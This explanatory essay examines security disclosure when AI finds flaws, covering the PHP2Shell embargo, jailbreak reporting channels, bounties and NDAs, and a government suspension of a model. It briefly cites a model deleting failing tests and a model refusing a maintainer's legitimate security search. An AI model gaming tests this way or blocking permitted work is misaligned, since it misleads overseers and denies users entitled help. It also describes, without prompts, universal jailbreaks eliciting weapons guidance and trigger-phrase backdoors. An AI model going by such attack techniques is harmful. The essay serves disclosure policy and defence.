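Red Hat, the Linux distributor, has argued on both sides. Its 2015 article *The hidden costs of embargoes* complained that open source projects worked in public except on security, and called for a more open process. In October 2026, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defended coordination on Red Hat's behalf, arguing that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. A Spanish article of the same title, MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), explains the reasoning. After someone finds a flaw, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell the people who run the software how to protect themselves, and they can do this well only if they trust one another with the information.

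Red Hat had recently complained that the finders of Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine, told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux. Somebody also leaked the details of another flaw, Dirty Frag, which forced the researcher to publish before anyone had a patch. Torvalds's argument is about the work of fixing the kernel, and it applies less to the distributors who must then deliver the fix to most users.

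Red Hat also sells early fixes, so it has a commercial interest in coordination, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. But most of the argument supports an embargo of a few days at the end, when a fix exists and distributors are preparing it. This is the only kind of embargo that the kernel's developers still allow for bugs that people find without AI.

### A severe flaw in PHP

PHP is an open source programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers fixed two critical vulnerabilities, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server under certain conditions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind incomplete data, which PHP would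 later treat as valid.

PHP's developers had kept the first flaw secret for 71 days. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security firm Calif reported it on 11 August, after searching with one of OpenAI's models. Another firm, Wiz, reported its own findings on 24 August, and on 18 September OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault with further ways to attack it. Then one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, said his team used an advanced AI model to find the same bugs that night.

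On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers leaked. PHP's developers announced the fix and brought the release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. The next morning Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence, shipped it to its users more than six hours before the planned release. Lorenc said attackers were already using the flaws, but the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called the early release a unilateral breach of the embargo. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) also concludes that the reports of attacks did not hold up. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches.

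This embargo was probably worth having, even though it leaked in many ways. According to Amazon's records, the first known attempt to exploit the flaws came around day 67. Earlier attempts may have gone unnoticed, but if the developers had published the flaws on 11 August, attackers everywhere could have used them against websites that had no patch to install. A shorter embargo would have been better, because a second team had independently found the flaws by day 13, and each new finder made a leak more likely.

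Secrecy may also have made the repair worse. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. One came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Public review might have caught the mistake, as Stenberg hopes it will catch mistakes at curl, but it would also have shown attackers the original flaw.

All this supports curl's rule more than the kernel's. A minor flaw does little harm if it becomes public early, so hiding it is mostly wasted work. But if a flaw lets strangers take over web servers, even a few weeks of imperfect secrecy can prevent many attacks. The developers should spend those weeks only on the fix, and be ready to publish at a few hours' notice.

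OpenAI drew its own lessons from PHP and proposed a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software. Under the plan, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to search for ways around it. They then give a head start to organisations that can protect many users, such as distributors and hosting companies. Next they inform governments, and after that a wider circle of distributors and operators. Once the patch is out, they help people install it and publish guidance.

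Organisations qualify for early notice if they protect others, need time to act and can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision about who gets notice, and each organisation receives only the details it needs. The participants would reconsider the timing if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it or work on the fix stalled.

The plan sets no deadline, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long such periods should last. Its general rules, set out in *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), also avoid strict dates. The company usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the maintainer fails to act. This gives volunteers who can't work any faster more leeway than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but it is also closer to CERT's old practice, under which some vendors left flaws unfixed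 for years.

### Early fixes for members

While curl and the kernel opened their reports, several companies built closed groups that share flaws and fixes before the public hears of them. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. *Security and Vendor response*, Saini's analysis for the industry body OpenUK, reports Anthropic's estimate that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open source projects.

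In June, Chainguard started a group called Athena, whose members include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. A member submits a flaw through an encrypted website and chooses who can see it and how long it stays secret. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and prepares a fix. Members and Chainguard's paying customers get the repaired software before everyone else. Within a few weeks, the company said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. IBM and Red Hat sell a similar service, Lightwell, whose most exclusive tier was at first open only to financial companies.

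These companies start from the same facts as Torvalds. He concludes that AI is so fast that a flaw is not secret even before it is patched, so developers may as well work in public. The companies conclude that the most important users should install a patch before it is published, because a published patch becomes an exploit within hours. Both can be right about the risk, but the companies' approach leaves everybody else running software with a flaw that already has a fix. It also collects thousands of unpublished flaws in one place, which would be far more valuable to attackers than the vendor-sec list was in 2011. Every member that installs a fix early could also leak it.

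Saini calls the companies' reasoning "not obviously wrong", but objects that paying customers now get fixes first for software that everyone shares. Red Hat has promised to send Lightwell's fixes back to the original projects. To check promises like this, Saini proposes measuring how long the public waits for a fix after members receive it, and what share of the flaws ever get a public fix. At the time of the analysis, no company published either number.

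Volunteers also complain that restrictions on AI models hinder their security work. When Madhavapeddy, who maintains cohttp, wanted to search it for related flaws before releasing the fix, Claude Fable refused to help because he was not part of Glasswing. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, did the search and found several. The restriction would not have stopped an attacker, who could also have used DeepSeek. The software company Red Hat complained that Glasswing had shared little information that anyone could act on.

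AI companies have begun to offer maintainers some help. Anthropic's OSS Scanner searches the code of projects that enrol, including curl. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI promised that security engineers would check its models' findings before sending them to maintainers, and would help write the patches. More than 30 projects had joined, including curl, Go and Python. Saini considers Patch the Planet the only part of the commercial schemes that gives maintainers themselves new abilities, but small compared with the services for paying customers.

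## How does a flaw in an AI model differ from a software bug?

The flaws that AI tools found in PHP, curl and the Linux kernel were ordinary bugs, and maintainers could repair them with ordinary patches. AI developers also have to deal with failures of the models themselves. A safety finding is anything that a developer or an outsider learns about how an AI model fails, misbehaves or could cause harm, or about how to prevent it. There are at least six kinds:

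| Kind of safety finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A way round a safeguard | A certain wording gets a chatbot to give instructions that it normally refuses to give. |
| Unwanted behaviour seen in tests | A model told to repair a program deletes the tests that the program was failing. |
| A real incident | A lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot made up. |
| A measured dangerous capability | In a trial, a model writes working exploits for most of a set of known flaws. |
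| A safety method or test | A company builds a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons. |
| A flaw that a model finds in other people's software | A security firm uses a model to find a way of taking over web servers that run PHP. |

A disclosure rule that suits one of these may be useless or harmful for another. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, is most like Smallpic's vulnerability. Attackers can use the details, the company can do something about it, and a deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. But if researchers find that a model is good at writing exploits, there is nothing to patch, and the model will be just as good at it after 90 days. After an incident, other users may need a warning at once, as the Therac-25 hospitals did. A safety method helps other companies only if they hear about it. But if a company publishes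 the questions in a safety test, developers may train their models on the answers and make the test worthless.

Existing rules fit best when a model finds a flaw in other people's software, because the flaw is then a normal vulnerability and the software has a maintainer as usual. The volume of reports is still a worry. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on such flaws in July 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

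Hazards and vulnerabilities can overlap. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers usually say "hazard" and security specialists say "vulnerability", but both terms may apply to the same flaw in an AI model. A chatbot that will recommend a fatal dose of a medicine could do so to a confused patient or to somebody planning a murder. A public warning is needed to protect the patient, but publishing the exact wording of the exchange would help the murderer.

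### No faulty line to correct

Suppose Smallpic's maintainer adds an AI model that writes captions for photographs. It should describe what people are doing but never name a private person from their face. Then a user finds a way to word a request so that the model names someone. The researcher who found Smallpic's memory flaw could point to the place in the code where a check was missing. This flaw can't be located that way, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and no single one of them is the mistake.

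The maintainer can train the model on more examples of refusals, change the instructions it receives with every photograph, or add a second program that removes names from captions. Any of these may make the failure rarer without ending it. The extra training may also make the model refuse to name the figure on a banknote.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the harm but leaves the vulnerable code in place. Most repairs to AI models are mitigations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early analysis that patches for machine learning systems often remove only part of the vulnerability and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. It recommended telling users as well as vendors about flaws, since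 users would have to make more of the security decisions themselves.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what "patching" would mean for an AI system, and whether people should simply presume that AI systems are vulnerable, which might make private reports unnecessary. But a company that presumes its chatbot can be tricked still has to find out which tricks to block.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

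Smallpic's exploit file works every time on a given version of the program. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request and then grant the same one a minute later.

Suppose a jailbreak works once in 50 attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.98ⁿ. An employee who checks a report of the jailbreak by trying it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and may reject a correct report. An attacker who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company halves the jailbreak's success rate, the attacker's chance over 200 attempts only falls to 87%.

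A repair is also harder to check in a model than in ordinary software. The researcher could test Smallpic's patch against the flaw by opening one file. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. A useful report therefore has to include how often the jailbreak worked and on which version of the model.

Companies that run a model on their own computers can at least notice hundreds of strange requests from one account and close the account, whereas nobody can see what an attacker does to a copy of Smallpic at home.

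### The same jailbreak at several companies

In March and April 2025, CERT/CC told seven AI developers about two jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) lists eight services affected by one jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven affected by the other. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought that such a widely shared weakness raised the risk of an attack.

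CERT/CC published its warning on 25 April. Five of the developers had received 50 days' notice, Meta 38 and X only 17. According to the warning, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, which called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was a flaw in the system's architecture. An outsider can't tell from the warning which companies had fixed what.

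These two attacks needed hardly any adjustment from one company's product to the next, which also makes an older CSET finding look out of date. CSET had described attacks on machine learning as brittle and often more impressive in the laboratory than in real use.

Ordinary software can have shared flaws too. If the rules of a communications protocol such as Bluetooth contain a mistake, every product that follows them inherits it. Spring and colleagues explain that a flaw in a protocol gets a single CVE number if nobody can use the protocol safely, which makes clear that the protocol's designers are responsible for fixing the flaw.

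A flaw in an AI model may have no clear owner to fix it. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a warning that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. For example, they can subtly alter a picture so that the program mistakes what is in it. CERT/CC could have contacted the people who devised the method, but they hadn't put it into the products at risk, and another academic paper would not fix those products. CERT/CC also had no easy way to find out which companies had used the method. It concluded that the usual approach, which treats the vendor as the best party to fix a flaw, may not suit some problems in AI.

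Even when the companies are known, a common release date like the one Linux distributors use may not work, because some AI developers may have only a partial mitigation by then.

### Why open weights are not open source

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, and people often call these models open source. Having the weights lets people run the model on a million inputs and record the answers, but they can't read the weights as the researcher read Smallpic's code and notice that a check is missing.

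CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* makes a similar point about companies that build someone else's model into their products. The model may be opaque to them, because they can't examine it by reviewing source code or with most code analysis tools. Even its developers may find it hard to interpret how it works internally. Researchers can study what parts of a model do, but they are still far from being able to read it line by line like a program.

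This weakens Raymond's case for openness. A volunteer who understands a bug in Smallpic can send the maintainer three lines of code for other people to check, but one who retrains a model can send back only a new set of numbers, which the developer would have to test from scratch. Hidden sabotage is also harder to find in a model. Andres Freund could trace a half-second delay to a malicious script in XZ Utils, but if a developer had trained a model to misbehave when given a secret phrase, a suspicious user might test it for months without trying that phrase. Developers who also publish their training data and training code give outsiders more to investigate, and their models are closer to open source.

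Developers also can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Smallpic's maintainer can't force website operators to update either, but the operators want their sites to be safe, so they have a reason to install the patch. With an open-weight model, the person running the copy may be the attacker, who has a reason to keep the old version. Attackers can also retrain their copy to remove its safeguards, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

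Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore does little to stop a determined attacker with a private copy of the model. Secrecy may protect a business that has built a customer service chatbot on the same model, because outsiders can attack the chatbot but not alter it. That business is in much the same position as a website running Smallpic. If warned, it can add a filter or switch to another model, though CERT/CC notes that products tied to a particular third-party model can be hard to update.

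### Does publication help attackers more in AI?

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two critics, master's students who had built and published their own version, pointed out that embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month.

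Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that AI researchers were importing conclusions from software without checking whether the reasons for them still held. They argued as follows:

1. Publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders only if a good defence exists and they can afford to put it in place. Software usually meets this condition, because developers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it.
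2. AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are much harder to change than code. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They took advantage of the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful a habit to give up.
3. Detecting AI-generated material doesn't generally solve this. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and a detector for fake voices might have to listen to everybody's calls.
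4. Attackers are less likely to discover the knowledge for themselves. It is usually harder to make a scientific discovery than to find one more software bug, and much of the expertise belongs to mainstream AI researchers.
5. The defenders are sometimes large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own. They could have made the discovery anyway, so they gain less from its publication.

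From this they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, and accepted that other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, might outweigh the harm.

They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasoned this way, the whole field would publish. They thought each researcher should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make.

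The argument is strongest for research that gives people a new ability, such as imitating voices. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about that kind of research, not about flaws in a company's model. The fourth premise is doubtful for many jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can try different wordings. Longpre and colleagues report that people post many jailbreaks on social media. The first premise is also questionable, since developers have sometimes repaired AI flaws quickly.

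OpenAI, for example, heard about an earlier jailbreak of ChatGPT on 16 December 2024 and had mitigated it by 30 January 2025, according to a CERT/CC notice by Cullen updated that day. That took at most 45 days, half of Project Zero's usual deadline. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so its users didn't have to install anything, an advantage Smallpic's maintainer didn't have. Spring and colleagues note that Apple, too, once fixed a flaw in Face ID, its facial recognition lock, by improving the machine learning models behind it.

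Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can accommodate these cases. They list central control over a system as something that makes a defence easier to deliver, and they say that developers can repair a technology that is itself defective. But the OpenAI case also supports their doubts about patching. OpenAI had blocked one route round its safeguards, and on 6 March 2025, five weeks after the notice's update, it heard about another that the same researcher, Dave Kuszmar, had found. This second jailbreak was the one that affected eight services.

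A short embargo on disclosing a jailbreak makes sense when the developer runs the model, because the developer can use the time to block the jailbreak. But waiting may produce no defence when an attacker has an open-weight model, or when many people could misuse a dangerous capability.

### "AI is software"

Some security specialists think these differences matter less than they seem to. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow somebody to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. Spring and colleagues use this definition, which covers programming mistakes, poor design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. If a bank's chatbot shows one customer another customer's statement, it has violated the bank's security policy, whether the fault lies in the code or the model's weights.

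CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also describes AI as software and has told AI engineers to adopt identifiers such as CVE numbers. When Spring and colleagues wrote, an AI flaw without a CVE number could easily escape the attention of the people responsible for dealing with it. US civilian agencies had to "patch all known vulnerabilities", but they usually understood this to mean those in a national database, which required a CVE number for every entry. Commercial scanning tools also relied heavily on the numbers.

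This is a good argument for making companies responsible for AI flaws. It doesn't establish that the same deadlines will work, because assigning a CVE number to a flaw doesn't make a complete fix available when only a partial mitigation exists. The argument also leaves open which policies count. For example, many people expect a chatbot to refuse to write an abusive letter, though few would expect a spell-checker to refuse to correct one.

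*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing flaws. To find out what reports companies had promised to accept, Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The sample included developers of large models, such as OpenAI and Google, and companies that sell AI applications or tools for building them.

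They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the vendors, or 36%. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, had policies that mentioned AI flaws. Those policies treated different flaws very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
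| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a confident but false answer) | 1 | 6 |

When a policy described a flaw by the security goal it violated, such as keeping data private, the vendor accepted it in 29 of 32 cases. This suggests that many vendors share CERT/CC's view when the damage looks familiar. Payments also support this. Of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

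Vendors gave several reasons for excluding the rest. Eight wanted proof of a real effect on security, seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model, and five objected that it could not be reproduced reliably. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be impossible. OpenAI said in its policy that problems with model safety "cannot be fixed directly". That may explain why a company doesn't want to pay for each report, but the problems could still harm its users. Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its rewards programme to cover attacks on its safeguards.

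The exclusions also cover much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues linked 320 publicly reported incidents to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such problems. The true share may be lower, because the database relies heavily on news coverage and journalists may never hear about a data theft.

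The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and a written policy does not fully show what a company does. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, did not mention AI flaws in its policy but had patched one that let hidden instructions run commands on a user's computer. Another eight vendors, including OpenAI, excluded AI problems from their main programmes but gave researchers a separate form or address for reporting them, without a reward.

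## Can outsiders report flaws in AI models?

Suppose a biologist who tests chatbots in her spare time finds a jailbreak that works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The jailbreak is universal, meaning it gets past the safeguards for many kinds of request, and the models now answer her questions about making biological weapons. The researcher who found Smallpic's flaw had one maintainer to write to, and both knew the custom of reporting flaws privately before publishing them. The biologist must find out where each of the four companies accepts reports, what it would let her publish, and whether it might ban or sue her for running the tests.

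Her discovery would not be unusual. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported such jailbreaks to companies, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. They argue that outsiders often have nowhere to report a jailbreak, and that companies that have a reporting channel usually require reporters to stay silent.

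### Where to send the report

Anthropic gives the biologist the most choice. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which rewards people for reporting flaws, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. She would have to apply through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which would forbid her to reveal what she learned. If she didn't want to sign, she could use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. She could also write to an email address that Anthropic gave in May 2026 in the rules of its bounty for ordinary security flaws.

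An outsider who wants to report a jailbreak to OpenAI would do best to get into a private programme, because the public bounty for safety problems that OpenAI opened in March excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). In July, OpenAI made its private bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also has a public form for reporting objectionable content, but designed it for ordinary users who get a bad answer.

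SpaceXAI excludes problems with its models from its bug bounty and asks people to report them to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

| Company | Route for jailbreaks | Who can use it | Reward | NDA |
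|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for biological jailbreaks | Applicants it accepts | Up to $35,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public form for biological jailbreaks | Anyone | None listed | None listed |
| Anthropic | Programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No |
| OpenAI | Bounty for biological jailbreaks | Applicants it accepts | $50,000 | Yes |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | Any user | None | None listed |
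| SpaceXAI | Email address | Anyone | None listed | None listed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate their case a little. Anthropic has a public form for reporting jailbreaks about biological weapons, although they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send one. Anthropic doesn't promise to reply, however, and the form has no rules about what the reporter may publish later. They also ask for year-round bounties, which Anthropic and OpenAI already had for biological jailbreaks when the essay appeared in August.

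Google deliberately excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants the programme to bring in security flaws that it can reward quickly, and says that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work by people from several fields. It tells users to report bad answers through the product, so that the report includes details such as which model gave the answer.

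This argument has some merit. A bounty works best when an employee can reproduce a flaw, fix it and pay the finder, which is hard with a jailbreak that succeeds once in 50 attempts. But when Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons, they could mark an answer as "Offensive/Unsafe" but not explain the method that had produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Google's earlier post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, described planned grants for specific researchers to study jailbreaks, which would not help an outsider who had already found one.

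### The risk of running the test

The biologist has probably broken the companies' rules by the time she has anything to report. AI companies forbid users to seek harmful answers, and they can close the account of anyone who does, or take legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such rules also deter people who test models in the public interest. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They described researchers who chose safer topics or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues, so it shows that the fear existed but not how many people it stopped.

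They asked companies for two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to sue people who test a system in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. Software researchers often have this protection already, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Of the seven AI companies in the 2024 survey, four offered partial legal protection and none offered full protection.

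The second promise was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts. A researcher can study a copy of Smallpic at home whatever its maintainer thinks of the work, but testing a company's chatbot requires an account that the company can close. Criminals might call themselves researchers to get this protection, so Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits vouch for people, or giving anyone whose account is suspended a reason and a way to appeal. Vouching would do little for a biologist who works alone. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to the research institute Stanford HAI.

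Anthropic's rules still have the gap that the letter complained about. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for technical flaws in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. It excludes "adversarial testing of our models" from the policy, but also invites people there to email it their jailbreaks. The biologist is therefore invited to report her finding but has no clear protection for the work that led to it. She would be safer in the bounty programme, where Anthropic authorises participants to do red teaming and gives them free access to a model with its current safeguards.

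*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) combined the safe harbour with a plan for passing reports on. According to a summary by Cohen and Sherrets, who helped write the paper, it called for standard flaw reports, clear rules for testers and a central hub to collect flaws and share them among organisations, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others (*HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). Both work for HackerOne, which earns money from disclosure programmes, but CERT/CC notified seven developers about two jailbreaks, which supports their point about shared flaws.

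### One form for many recipients

In the summer of 2026 several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open source system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI companies, security bodies such as CERT/CC, and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from AI developers. They found five problems:

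1. People don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels. It was also unclear what would happen to a report: only three of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous, and nine allowed public disclosure.
2. The systems accept different things. Some take only security vulnerabilities and others only real incidents, and they sort harms into categories that don't match.
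3. They ask different questions. One OpenAI form has seven fields and a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Most ask for no more than the model's name, although a flaw may appear only in one version of Claude, or only when people use it inside another company's product.
4. Recipients seldom pass reports on. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for working with other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.
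5. Few systems warn about illegal evidence. If an image generator produces sexual pictures of children, a person who saves one to prove it may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 forms, from the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail. The system then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The biologist could download the report and send it herself, or select all four companies and CERT/CC from a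 list and have FLARE-AI send it to them.

This would save her time, but it can't make a company respond. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and some of the channels they surveyed are already changing. Anthropic, for instance, has closed an older disclosure programme and now sends reporters to its bounty. Sending a jailbreak to five organisations also means it could leak from any of them. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, partly because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

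### What the biologist may publish

A researcher who joins Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks may tell people that the programme exists and that she takes part, but she may not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever she submits, indefinitely. OpenAI's terms are equally broad. In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications".

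Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that under such agreements, a researcher who submits a jailbreak to Anthropic may not be free to tell Google about it. For ordinary security flaws, however, Anthropic asks people to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict this. It is hard to see why researchers should be less free to report a jailbreak for biological weapons to the companies that could block it.

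The companies also grade the reports themselves. Anthropic sets its rewards with an internal rubric, so the biologist could not check whether it had judged her finding fairly. A company that advertises how well its model resists attacks has a reason to rate a successful attack as less serious. According to Gleave, companies that listen to FAR.AI's findings often dispute how severe they are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also makes companies reluctant to acknowledge reports.

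There is still a good case for some secrecy. Smallpic's exploit file becomes nearly useless once every website has installed the patch, but a model's instructions for growing a dangerous germ stay dangerous after the company blocks the jailbreak that produced them. The jailbreak itself may still work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Anthropic also shows participants the harmful questions it uses for testing, and letting participants post those questions online would be unsafe.

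All of this applies to the exact prompts, questions and answers, but not to the fact that a model had a universal jailbreak or to how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave make roughly the same distinction. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs under an NDA, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that without such terms, some people will publish their jailbreaks on social media, sell them or refuse to take part.

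In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who the reporters are, accept jailbreaks all year, and grade them by a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay them a bounty funded by the companies, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

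This would be a great improvement for the biologist, who could report once, under one set of rules. But companies would have to join voluntarily and pay for a body that might publicly embarrass them. The plan also sets no length for the embargo, and CERT/CC's early history suggests that without a firm date, some companies would leave repairs unfinished for years. Part of the system already exists, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to exchange information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much the companies use this arrangement.

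### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government received a report of a jailbreak, and the result was little like coordinated disclosure. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, because of its hacking ability. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In their tests the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Amazon's engineers gave a report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

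Accounts of that day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. That evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

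The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that officials also suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company.

More than 40 security specialists soon signed a letter against the order. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reports that the signatories objected that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. Stamos added that demonstration code helps defenders understand a flaw, as well as helping attackers, and that Fable 5, unlike Mythos, could not turn such code into a complete automatic attack.

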